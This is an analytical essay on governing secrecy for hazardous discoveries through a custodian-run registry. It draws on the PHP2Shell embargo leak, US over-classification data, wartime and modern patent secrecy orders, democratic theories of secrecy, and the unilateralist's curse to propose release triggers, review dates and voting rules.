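Also on Saturday, someone tried to exploit the flaws on a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them. The attacker may have learned of the flaws from a leak or discovered them independently.

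The leak became public on Tuesday 20 October, when the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online and revealed that there was something to look for. In TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026), an OpenAI researcher says people everywhere immediately started hunting for the flaws, so the PHP team brought the release forward a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of a working attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. On Wednesday morning, Chainguard released fixed software more than six hours before the agreed time, which let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

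Lorenc said that other members of the circle had confirmed attacks, and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. The PHP Foundation's board member replied that they had seen only failed attempts. Barnes agrees with the Foundation, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. Amazon's records show that attackers had started trying before Lorenc acted, which partly supports him. But he decided for 100 vendors without the PHP team's agreement, and nobody has shown that the extra six hours protected more people than they endangered.

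### What happened to the websites

Many organisations took their sites offline until they could install the fix. They included more than 30 British government services and public bodies in France, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) puts the total in the hundreds. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation also limited access to their sites.

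Attempted attacks rose sharply once the fix was out. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and eventually millions. Few appear to have succeeded. By 26 October a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had made easy to break into, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Three days later, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successes. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, also reports that another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign against about two dozen targets, some linked to the US government.

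Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks the embargo largely held and probably protected many servers, but that it was also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Attackers may have been close to overcoming that difficulty, since Trail of Bits, another security firm, had built an attack that its chief executive said worked reliably on ordinary servers, and kept it private. Closing a site for a day therefore looks like a reasonable precaution, even though mass attacks did not follow.

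The release of a fix for the website software WordPress had gone much worse in July. Attackers worked out the flaw from the fix within hours, and ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation* records thousands of attack sessions in three hours the following night.

### Widening the circle late

The ten-week PHP embargo became public two days before it was due to end. One case cannot show when leaks usually happen, but a leak is more likely when more organisations know. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking on any day. If 100 organisations know for 70 days, the chance of a leak is 99.9 per cent. If five know for the first 63 days and all 100 for the last seven, the chance falls to 64 per cent. If the first stage stays at 63 days and the last is cut to two, it falls to 40 per cent.

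A custodian should therefore bring in the people who design the defence first and those who only distribute it last. The first stage can be long; Microsoft worked confidentially on DNA screening for ten months. The custodian should also tell recipients to avoid hints, because a remark as vague as the one Chainguard heard can be enough for someone with a good AI model to work out the rest.

### When to release a registry entry

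Four events should make a custodian consider release. None should automatically lead to full publication, because the best response depends on what defenders can do with the information.

| Event | Evidence that it has happened | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| A defence is ready | Independent tests show that it works, and the people who need it can get it | Distribute the defence, then publish the details once most of them have it |
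| Others have found the hazard | An unconnected person reports it, or AI systems repeatedly find it without seeing the entry | Invite the finder into the circle and speed up the defence |
| Secrecy has failed | Details are circulating, or someone has tried to use the hazard | Send prepared instructions to defenders that day |
| The review date has passed | Nobody has renewed the reason for secrecy | Have an independent reviewer decide within a fixed time |

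After a defence is designed, it still has to be produced and distributed. If the maker of the faulty door lock can replace 2,000 locks a week, protecting 40,000 homes takes 20 weeks. Meanwhile, burglars who examine a new part may work out what was wrong with the old one, as attackers did with the WordPress fix. When a defence reveals the hazard, the custodian should stockpile enough to supply everyone at about the same time, or start with the homes most at risk.

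When an honest researcher rediscovers a problem under embargo, the fix becomes more urgent, but that is a poor reason to publish early. Two groups reported the PHP problem on the same day, and if the team had published it then, attackers would have had ten weeks to use it before the fix was ready.

The custodian needs to decide in advance what counts as evidence of a leak. It could alert the circle after a rumour, bring the release forward after a failed attempt, and release the defence at once after a confirmed success. One named person should make that decision, with a deputy on call, and everyone in the circle should agree beforehand to follow it. The custodian often won't know whether an attacker stole the idea or discovered it, as with the attempt that Amazon recorded, but defenders need the same help either way.

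When the review date passes, the reviewer can release the parts that no longer need protection, but must give a new reason and review date for withholding the rest. Information should not be published automatically just because its review date has passed.

### A hazard with no defence in sight

A deadline is useful in software because it pressures a company that can fix the flaw. If nobody can remove the hazard, a deadline serves no such purpose. Publishing without a defence also fails the earlier break-even test, even if attackers probably already know of the hazard.

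The best argument for publishing anyway is that if more people look for a defence, someone might find one. A custodian can test this in stages, for example by giving five experts a year to look and, if they fail, adding experts from a different field before considering anyone else. It should also count indirect defences, such as controlling a scarce material (as governments do with nuclear material), watching for signs that someone is preparing an attack, or planning how to recover from one.

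If the secret leaks before a defence exists, the custodian should first contact the people who can apply these indirect measures. It should avoid publicly confirming the leaked details, because attackers would then know which of many rumours to believe.

### Publishing a warning without the method

A custodian can sometimes tell the public what to do without explaining the danger. Since July 2025, Project Zero has published the name of the affected product and the report date within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details. This gives companies that depend on the product time to prepare. Chainguard's experience showed that it is also riskier than it looked, because a product's name can now be enough for an AI model to start a successful search for the flaw.

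The custodian can measure this risk by running the earlier AI rediscovery test without the draft warning and then with it. If the system finds the hazard in one of 20 attempts without the warning and nine of 20 with it, the warning reveals too much. For technologies that need laboratory tests, specialists should also judge whether the system's answers would work in practice.

Advice that protects against several dangers reveals the least about any one of them. "Fit a second bolt to outside doors" helps people with the faulty lock without identifying it, whereas "replace this model" shows burglars which doors to try. But the advice has to be specific enough to follow. Website owners could act on the PHP alarm before they understood the flaws because they knew how to take a site offline. If the custodian cannot name anything useful for the public to do, it should send the warning only to people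 who can start work on a defence.

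## Preventing secrecy from spreading

A custodian can have sensible rules on release and still add more secrets each year than it releases. The US government has had expiry dates on classification and appeals against it for decades. Yet the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress on what to release, still treats over-classification as a priority in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

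### Why secret areas grow

Officials who release a secret by mistake can lose their jobs or go to prison, while those who withhold something needlessly are rarely punished. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks concluded in 2004 that nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of over-classification. Rules can also make reviewers too cautious. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the government's handling of secrets, said in its *2017 Report to the President* that reviewers who kept old records closed were probably applying their guidance correctly, but that the guidance was too cautious.

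New documents also inherit old markings. A limited number of officials can decide that a piece of information is secret (original classification). People with clearances who reuse that information then copy the marking (derivative classification). For fiscal year 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and about 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. One agency later reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but inspectors found that most were email replies or forwarded messages.

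A registry would have this problem too, especially if it adopts the OPCW's rule that a document is normally classified at least as high as its most sensitive source. Quoting one tier 3 sentence in a 20-page budget paper would then put the whole paper in tier 3. If authors mark each paragraph separately, the custodian can remove the sentence and circulate the rest.

Finally, reviewing a secret usually costs more this year than keeping it. Suppose a review takes £2,000 of experts' time and storage costs £100 a year. A manager saves £1,900 that year by postponing the review, and next year's manager has the same choice. If every manager postpones it, after 20 years storage will have cost as much as the review, which still won't have been done. A custodian should therefore set aside a review budget that managers cannot spend on anything else.

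### What the official figures show

The last full set of US figures is for 2017. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) has newer figures for some measures but no totals for the most important ones.

| Measure | Fiscal year 2017 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who can create new secrets | 1,867 | 1,661 |
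| Original decisions | 58,501 | Not published |
| Derivative decisions | About 49 million | Not published |
| Cost to the government | $18.39 billion | Not published |
| Pages reviewed for release | 84 million, of which 55 per cent were declassified | Not published |
| Staff working mainly on declassification | Not published | 1,384 full-time equivalents |

The gaps date from September 2018, when the office's director suspended the collection of these statistics. Bradley (2018), in *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics*, told agencies he wanted a more accurate method. Six years later, the cost data the office did collect were still too erratic to use. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies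 had changed their accounting.

The older counts were also weak. Agencies estimated the number of derivative classification decisions from samples, and few of the people making the estimates were trained statisticians. In 2016 the State Department's inspector general found that the department's count left out documents created in the Secretary of State's own office (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The oversight office's acting director replied that an actual count was not feasible.

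Changes in counting methods also make trends hard to interpret. Agencies reported about 15 million derivative decisions in 2004, less than a third of the 2017 figure. Some of the increase probably came from counting more kinds of document, because in 2009 the Information Security Oversight Office began asking agencies to estimate all classified electronic documents. Between 2004 and 2017, the number of officials who could create new secrets fell by more than half, from the 4,007 in the office's *Report to the President 2004*, but this evidently did not stop other people from copying the markings.

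Even a perfect count of secrets would not show how many were justified. Inspectors found errors in 34 per cent of the 161 classified documents they checked in 2024, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, which is little evidence of whether the contents should have been secret. More worryingly, they found that eight of the nine classification guides they examined were deficient. Officials copy their decisions from these guides, so a mistake in one can spread to thousands of documents.

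### Two commissions and the 2010 law

In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation. Unlike most regulation, it covers things the public cannot see. The commission counted about 400,000 new Top Secret designations in 1995, nearly all of them derivative. It wanted Congress to put the classification system into law and to make most secrets expire after ten years unless an agency justified keeping them. Congress did not pass such a law, and presidents still set most of the rules by executive order.

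The 9/11 Commission mostly described the harm from excessive secrecy rather than measuring it. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, later said that about three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been secret, but this was one reader's impression of an unusual set of files. The commission's own records also show how hard it is to reverse a decision to classify something. The commission wanted the public to see its 7,000-word summary of intelligence given to presidents before the attacks and its interviews with senior officials, but the Public Interest Declassification Board reported in May 2026 that these were still classified.

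The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 was meant to change officials' incentives, but it set no target for reducing secrecy. It required training for people who classify documents, let agencies consider accurate classification when giving staff awards, and required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies by 2013 and again by 2016.

There is little evidence that the law reduced over-classification. Reported original classification decisions fell from 258,633 in 2005 to 53,425 in 2015, but that period begins five years before the law, and the number rose by 49 per cent in 2017. Nobody measured the share of secrets that were unjustified before and after the law. The inspectors' evaluations did expose poor practice, including the State Department's incomplete count.

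### Informal labels

Officials can also restrict information without classifying it. US agencies created more than 100 labels, such as "sensitive but unclassified" and "for official use only", some with their own rules and others with none. An official could apply one without showing that disclosure would damage national security. The labels often had no expiry date and no appeal process.

In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to replace their own rules for sensitive unclassified information with a single system for controlled unclassified information. Agencies had until the end of 2020 to issue their policies, but only half had done so by the end of fiscal year 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish in December 2029. The pandemic caused some of the delay, and many agencies slowed down in 2022 because they expected the White House to change the rules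 again.

Informal restrictions in a registry could start with a remark such as "better not to discuss this outside the group". The custodian should treat any lasting request for silence as a proposed entry, with a specific reason and a review date. If nobody will write down a reason, the request should lapse.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

The best evidence of the harm secrecy does comes from wartime patents. From 1940 to 1945, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 applications, most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The office lifted nearly all the orders together at the end of the war.

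This lets researchers compare long and short periods of secrecy. An invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months, and the release date depended on the war rather than on each invention's merits. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), drawing on work by the economist Daniel Gross, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations from later patents than secret patents filed in 1940 did. Citations are a rough sign of how much other inventors built on an idea. On its own, this gap could also reflect differences between the inventions of 1940 and 1945.

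*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) also found that firms that received the secrecy orders shifted their patenting away from the affected classes of technology. The effect lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after the secrecy ended. An earlier version of the study, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), found that the orders kept the technology out of the public domain, but also reduced and delayed later inventions, discouraged new entrants from patenting and restricted commercial use.

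The orders were not random, which limits what the study can prove. Officials chose inventions that mattered to the war, and demand for those technologies would have changed in peacetime anyway. Patent counts also miss inventions that firms stopped patenting but continued to develop as trade secrets. An enemy might not have used a secret invention even if it had been published.

A registry would cover far fewer ideas, many with no commercial use, so its economic cost should be much smaller. The firms' change of direction is more relevant, because scientists who lose the right to publish on a subject after reporting a hazard may also move to another field. The registry would then lose the people best able to build a defence. The custodian should therefore restrict only specific results and leave the scientist free to publish on the rest of the subject.

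### Patent secrecy today

Secrecy orders continued in peacetime under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Patent Office staff screen every application against a list of sensitive technologies and send possible matches to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue an order. Inventors who break it can face fines, prison and the loss of their patent rights.

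The screening list is classified. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that the latest public version dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can ask the office to lift an order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but they may not know why the agency objected. They can also seek compensation, a right that a congressional committee called "more illusory than real" in 1980.

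In peacetime, an invention secrecy order expires after a year unless the government renews it. Figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that this time limit does little to limit secrecy.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
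| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

Over the five years, agencies imposed 674 orders and lifted 81. Even in 2024, the busiest year for releases, they lifted only about one in 154 of the orders in force at the start of the year. At that rate, the average order would last 154 years. The total reached 6,543 in fiscal year 2025, according to *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion of patent law.

Most of the orders may still be justified, since nearly all cover inventions made by the government or its contractors, and some weapon designs stay dangerous for decades. But one application for a cipher device, filed in 1936, did not become a patent until 2000, long after the device was obsolete. A yearly deadline achieves little if the agency that wants secrecy can renew the order without persuading anyone else.

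Nestor also points out that since 2013 inventors have been freer to disclose an invention publicly before applying for a patent. A secrecy order may therefore come after the information is public. A registry's custodian should repeat its search for public versions of a hazard before every renewal.

### High walls around narrow areas

In 1982, the panel under Dale Corson, whose criteria the Maryland group adapted, proposed a different way to contain secrecy. It advised the government to protect a few clearly defined subjects strictly and leave the rest of science open, which people usually summarise as building high walls around narrow areas.

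Its report influenced NSDD-189, the 1985 presidential directive that keeps fundamental research open unless the government formally classifies it. The directive makes it harder for officials to restrict research without taking responsibility for classifying it. The government reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, weeks after the anthrax attacks, according to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*.

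The directive has kept most university research open, but it allows restrictions set by other laws. Export controls can therefore still apply, and they were one of the obstacles to sharing the bird flu papers with selected readers. The directive also covers only federally funded research.

Strict secrecy works better for some subjects than others. It suits nuclear weapons because few scientists need the design details, and anyone building a weapon also needs material that is hard to make. US law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory, and most scientists accept this.

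Cryptography needed a looser arrangement. In the 1980s the US government tried to make academics submit papers on codes to the NSA before publication. Researchers objected that a good code should stay secure even if everything but the key is public, and that publishing how it works lets critics find its flaws. The government gave up compulsory review, and many researchers agreed to send the NSA their papers voluntarily. This was manageable in a field whose main journal published about 20 papers a year, while the American Society for Microbiology's journals published 6,000.

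A registry could follow the cryptographers by identifying the smallest piece of information that has to stay secret. In the door lock example, only the method of using the flaw has to be secret. The maker's name, the theory of locks and the custodian's scoring method can be public unless they point to the flaw. No rule should make all work in a field secret from the moment it is produced, because researchers would need permission before they knew whether they had found anything dangerous.

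### Expiry dates

Most classified US records are due for automatic release after 25 years, but agencies can exempt some of them and usually review the rest before release. In 2017 reviewers declassified 55 per cent of the pages they examined in these 25-year reviews. They declassified only 35 per cent of the pages they examined from older records that had already been exempted once.

Much of this review is pass or fail, so one sensitive sentence can keep a whole document closed until its next review at 50 years. When someone requests a specific document, reviewers remove the sensitive parts. They released 51 per cent of requested material in full and 40 per cent in part. People probably request documents that are easier to release, but the Information Security Oversight Office attributes much of the difference in release rates to the more precise method of removing sensitive parts.

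AI can reduce the cost of this work. By June 2024 the State Department had reviewed 450,000 diplomatic cables with help from AI. That volume shows the method is practical but not how often it makes mistakes, and a wrong release from a registry could be disastrous. A custodian could use AI on its own secure computers to suggest which passages no longer need protection, then have a person approve each release.

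Budgets, minutes and correspondence with no hazardous detail can become public automatically after, say, two years, without the independent review that a registry entry gets when its date passes. To keep a document closed, an official would have to identify the sensitive passage and explain the harm that releasing it could cause.

### Challenges and appeals

People with access to a secret can judge whether the secrecy is justified, so US rules let them challenge its classification. In 2017 they made 721 formal challenges, and 58 of them (8 per cent) succeeded at least in part. The Defense Department accounted for 677 of the challenges, and the six largest intelligence agencies for only three. Almost a quarter of agencies had no formal procedure for challenging a classification.

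An appeals panel drawn from several agencies has been far more willing to overrule secrecy, upholding agencies' decisions in full only 7 per cent of the time, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). The two rates are not directly comparable, because the panel mostly hears requests for older records from persistent members of the public. Still, the gap suggests that agencies judge their own secrets poorly.

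The panel's weakness is that it is slow. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones, which left about 1,200 waiting. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about 50 years. One appeal, filed in 2014, concerned records of American involvement in Laos in 1961, and the panel took ten years to release them in full.

A registry should let any approved reader challenge an entry's tier, under the same rules that apply to appeals by people who were refused access. It should pay for enough independent reviewers to decide each challenge within, say, 60 days. Readers who expect to lose access for complaining will keep quiet, so managers should also give credit for successful challenges in performance reviews.

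The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's classification guide is a good model for making registry entries easier to challenge. The agency merged its separate guides into one, and for each item its officials wrote why the information needs protection, what damage disclosure would do, and how to discuss the subject without revealing the secret. In a registry, the explanation of how to discuss the subject would give staff wording they can safely use in an email, which would stop many ordinary documents from becoming secret.

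### Measures that would reveal growth

A registry that adds 40 entries a year and releases 10 per cent of the entries it holds each year will have about 380 after 30 years and never more than 400. If it instead released entries at the 2024 rate for patent secrecy orders, it would have about 1,090 after 30 years and still be growing. It would also need far more experts to review them.

If the registry adds *a* entries a year and releases a share *r* of its stock each year, the total levels off at *a*/*r*. A custodian can use this to see early whether its reviewers will keep up. It should not release dangerous entries to meet a target, but if *r* stays near zero, it needs to admit fewer entries or find more money for reviews.

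Several measures would show whether secrecy is spreading.

| Measure | Warning sign | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New entries per year | They rise faster than the number of hazards assessed | Science is producing more real dangers |
| Share released or moved to a lower tier at review | It stays near zero for years | The registry admits only the worst hazards |
| Share of challenges that succeed | It is high, or almost nobody makes a challenge | Readers challenge only obvious mistakes, or entries are well justified |
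| Restricted documents per entry | They multiply while the number of entries stays the same | A defence needs a lot of technical work |
| Overdue reviews | The backlog grows each year | A few difficult entries are taking unusually long |

Because each measure has an innocent explanation, the custodian also needs to test directly whether entries are too restricted. The yearly recheck of refused readers and orders could also cover a random sample of entries, including ones that nobody has challenged. If the outside reviewers judge 15 of 50 to be too restricted, the best estimate for the whole registry is 30 per cent, though the true share could be from about 18 to 45 per cent. The reviewers should also look for entries that are too lightly protected, so that the test does not reward them only for recommending release.

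## Who has the right to decide

Reviewers who judge whether an entry is too restricted are deciding for people who will never read it. Those people bear the risk if the registry publishes a hazard too early, and if it keeps the hazard secret and an attacker later uses it, the victims will have had no chance to object or prepare. Even an honest and competent custodian needs to be able to explain who gave it the authority to choose for them.

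In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska describes two problems with government secrecy. People can't hold officials to account for actions they don't know about, and they lose their part in making the policies that govern them. The second problem remains even if every secret decision is good.

### Secrets with public rules

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in a 1999 essay, *Democratic Secrecy*, that a democracy can keep secrets if its citizens can openly debate the rules for keeping them. Some policies fail if everyone knows the details, but citizens might well agree to them if asked. For a registry, this would mean publishing the criteria for keeping an entry secret, the kinds of people who can read it, and the procedure for releasing it.

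Thompson and Amy Gutmann also distinguished shallow secrets, which people know are being kept from them, from deep secrets, which people don't know exist. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Mokrosinska argues that voters authorise a government to make decisions within agreed limits, and that those decisions bind even people who disagree with them or never look at them. She concludes that voters can also authorise decisions they are not allowed to see, as long as the limits are public and someone checks that officials respect them. Her argument covers only shallow secrets, because nobody can obey or challenge a restriction they have never heard of.

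A publicly announced registry could pass this test, but a compartment hidden from its overseers could not. The custodian can publish the number of compartments without naming their subjects.

Public rules can still weaken over time. Mokrosinska argues that "necessity" sets no stable limit on secrecy, because each new threat is a reason to lower the threshold again. The British government used a veto meant for exceptional cases to block the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner observed that the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional. To make an exception, a registry's custodian should therefore need approval from the body that wrote the rules, and the exception should expire unless that body renews it.

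### The secret rules for testing AI

The rules for deciding can be secret too, as in a current American dispute over AI. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI models before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the participating companies had agreed to the arrangement, but that the government did not plan to publish it. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

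The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records in September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) said the records' value was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review. The government agreed that month to a process for handling the request, but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

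Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 60 pages it withheld. These included the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could use a model before its release. The government said that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that it could not release any part separately. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

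The framework is a shallow secret, since everyone knows it exists, but it fails Thompson's test because the published order gives only an outline and the public can't debate the rules. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of campaign groups, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that security might justify withholding some parts, but says the government must disclose the standards, requirements and structure. It also warns that sharing the rules only with the largest AI companies could help them shape regulation in their favour.

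The government has a plausible case for hiding a customer list or a test that a developer could learn to cheat, but it is much harder to justify hiding who makes the decision and how a company can appeal. A registry should write its rules as a separate public document from the start, so that the rest is not kept secret because of one sensitive threshold.

### Sagar's doubts about oversight

Rahul Sagar, a political scientist, doubts that anyone can check secrets reliably, even when the rules are public. *Secrets and Leaks*, Jason Manosevitz's review of Sagar's 2013 book of the same name, explains his reasoning. Members of the US Congress depend on the executive for information about secret programmes, and those it briefs cannot lawfully tell the public. Judges are poorly placed to estimate the damage disclosure would do. They could hear disclosure cases in private, but *Rahul Sagar's Secret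 Leaks Reviewed by Eric Posner* notes that secret trials might damage the courts' reputation for neutrality.

Sagar therefore sees leaks as the main way for the public to learn about hidden wrongdoing. He does not celebrate this, because nobody elected the leakers and the public cannot tell which leaks to trust. He would keep leaking illegal, but thinks an official can be morally justified in breaking the law under five conditions, which Aftergood (2014) sets out in his own review, *Secrets and Leaks*:

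- The leak reveals an abuse of public authority.
- It rests on clear and convincing evidence.
- It does not pose a disproportionate threat to public safety.
- The leaker discloses as little as possible.
- The leaker acts openly, though Sagar allows anonymity when the wrongdoing is gross.

Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, calls Sagar's recommendations too impractical and too restrictive. The conditions are hard to apply. Aftergood thinks Snowden met most of them, but people still dispute whether he limited his disclosures enough and how much they endangered the public.

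Aftergood also thinks Sagar gives up on official oversight too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, the US government's own appeals panel overturned agencies' secrecy decisions fully in 27 per cent of the cases it reviewed and partly in another 41 per cent. Like the panel's more recent cases, these were all contested, but they show that officials will overrule other officials if they have the power to do so and can see the documents.

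Sagar's third condition rules out nearly every leak of a full registry entry, because the harm could be catastrophic. But Sagar's argument can justify leaks about the custodian's conduct, such as covering up a theft or letting a weapons programme use an entry, because an insider can reveal such conduct without explaining how the technology works.

### Expert rule and the accusation of bias

One alternative is to let experts decide. They can understand an entry, while a public vote would require telling everyone the secret. Elected officials may also know too little to judge a new technology. However, experts' knowledge does not settle how much risk other people should bear. Suppose publishing a result would save 1,000 lives through better medicine but add a 0.01 per cent chance of a disaster that kills ten million people, which is also 1,000 expected deaths. An expert can estimate both figures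 but has no special authority to say whether society should treat them as equal.

In *Secrecy, Security and Self-Government*, the journalist Barton Gellman similarly argues that a government can be good at protecting secrets and still have no legitimate claim to sole control over them.

Experts also have interests of their own. In April 2012, two weeks after the US advisory board voted on the bird flu papers, one of its members, Michael Osterholm, complained to the National Institutes of Health that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". An anonymous source leaked his letter to *Nature*. According to Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, Osterholm made four main criticisms:

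- Most of the invited experts did this kind of flu research and had an interest in the result. He had suggested disinterested scientists, but the organisers did not invite them.
- Supporters of publication said it would help people watching for dangerous flu viruses, but nobody doing that work on the front line was there.
- The classified security briefing, which he thought had influenced many members, was one of the most incomplete he had ever attended.
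- Officials had already ruled out sharing the details with selected readers.

Osterholm voted with the losing side on Fouchier's paper, and the National Institutes of Health had not replied when *Nature* published its story. But his first two points are about who attended the meeting, which is easy to check, and officials did rule out restricted access. His letter does not prove that anyone meant to rig the meeting, but a narrow choice of witnesses can bias a decision even if every member votes honestly.

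A registry could reduce this risk by letting each side of a dispute choose some of the witnesses. The organisation that paid for the research should not set the agenda. The custodian should publish the witnesses' affiliations, or give them to an outside overseer if publishing them would reveal the hazard.

### What people in other countries can claim

Citizens may be able to authorise their own government's secrets, but a pandemic would also kill people who never had a vote in that country. This is a serious gap in any defence of secrecy based on citizens' consent, and a national registry would have to fill it some other way.

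On Mokrosinska's reading, each country's law largely determines how far the human right to information extends, so the right offers little to a foreigner whom that law does not protect. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Serbia after its intelligence agency refused to give a campaign group information that the country's own information commissioner had ordered it to provide. Mokrosinska points out that the court relied on the commissioner's order.

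A right to know about a risk also doesn't include a right to know how to cause it. People can reasonably demand to know whether a registry exists, who is responsible for it and what to do in an emergency. A custodian can share this information without revealing technical details, but it isn't enough for the public to check the custodian's judgment.

Countries that supply the material for research have a stronger claim. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization in 2007, after an Australian company had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine. It objected that poorer countries gave away their viruses and then could not afford the products. The international agreement on sharing samples and benefits grew out of that dispute. Fouchier's team had started from an Indonesian strain, so withholding its methods in 2012 could easily have revived the grievance.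 Osterholm warned that if such agreements ruled out restricted access for the Fouchier paper, the same problem would arise with the next one.

NSABB's *Draft Report for discussion by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012) later suggested that countries should jointly set the criteria for restricting flu research, while individual decisions should stay largely with research institutions. Indonesia would then have a say in the rules but not in individual cases. A registry could go further by letting a country that supplied essential material nominate a vetted scientist to read the resulting entry and argue for or against release. This would add one reader, while giving every government access would add at least 193.

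### The unilateralist's curse

Giving more people the power to release an entry makes a mistaken release more likely, even if they all want to do the right thing, because the person who acts is usually the one who most overestimates the benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose that any one of ten keepers can release an entry, that releasing it would be a mistake, and that each keeper has an independent 5 per cent chance of favouring release. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of a wrongful release is about 40 per cent. The same calculation gives the chance of a leak among several independent readers.

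In one model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus an independent random error, and the person acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, one person wrongly acts about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent.

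Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb as one of their historical examples. The few governments that knew how it worked all kept the mechanism secret until the late 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. The staff believed that secrecy let a small elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

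"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that people who could each release a hazard alone should defer to the group, either by accepting its decision or by becoming more cautious. A keeper who is alone in favouring release should ask why the others disagree and treat their disagreement as evidence. In one version of the paper's model, a sole decision-maker should act if they estimate the value of acting at above zero, but each of four decision-makers should act only if their estimate is above 1. Someone who can't discuss a hazard without spreading it can imagine how a vote would go, and release it only if a majority would probably agree.

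This advice would sometimes prevent good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle, but suggest that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. History is an especially poor guide for catastrophic technologies, because nobody would be left to record the worst failure. Ellsberg's case also involved a government misleading its citizens, so it is a better precedent for exposing a custodian's misconduct than for publishing a registry entry.

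### Choosing a voting rule

A vote protects against a single mistaken keeper, but if release needs everyone's consent, one overcautious keeper can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members as an example.

The table uses the same 5 per cent error rate for entries that should stay secret. For entries that should be released, it uses an invented 80 per cent chance that each keeper independently recognises this.

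| Votes needed for release, out of ten | Chance of releasing an entry that should stay secret | Chance of keeping an entry that should be released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 9% | Almost zero |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 6 (majority) | Almost zero | 3% |
| 8 | Almost zero | 32% |
| 10 (unanimity) | Almost zero | 89% |

Unanimity is therefore a poor rule unless staying silent does almost no harm. A majority rule does well on both counts, and requiring four votes would do even better on these figures.

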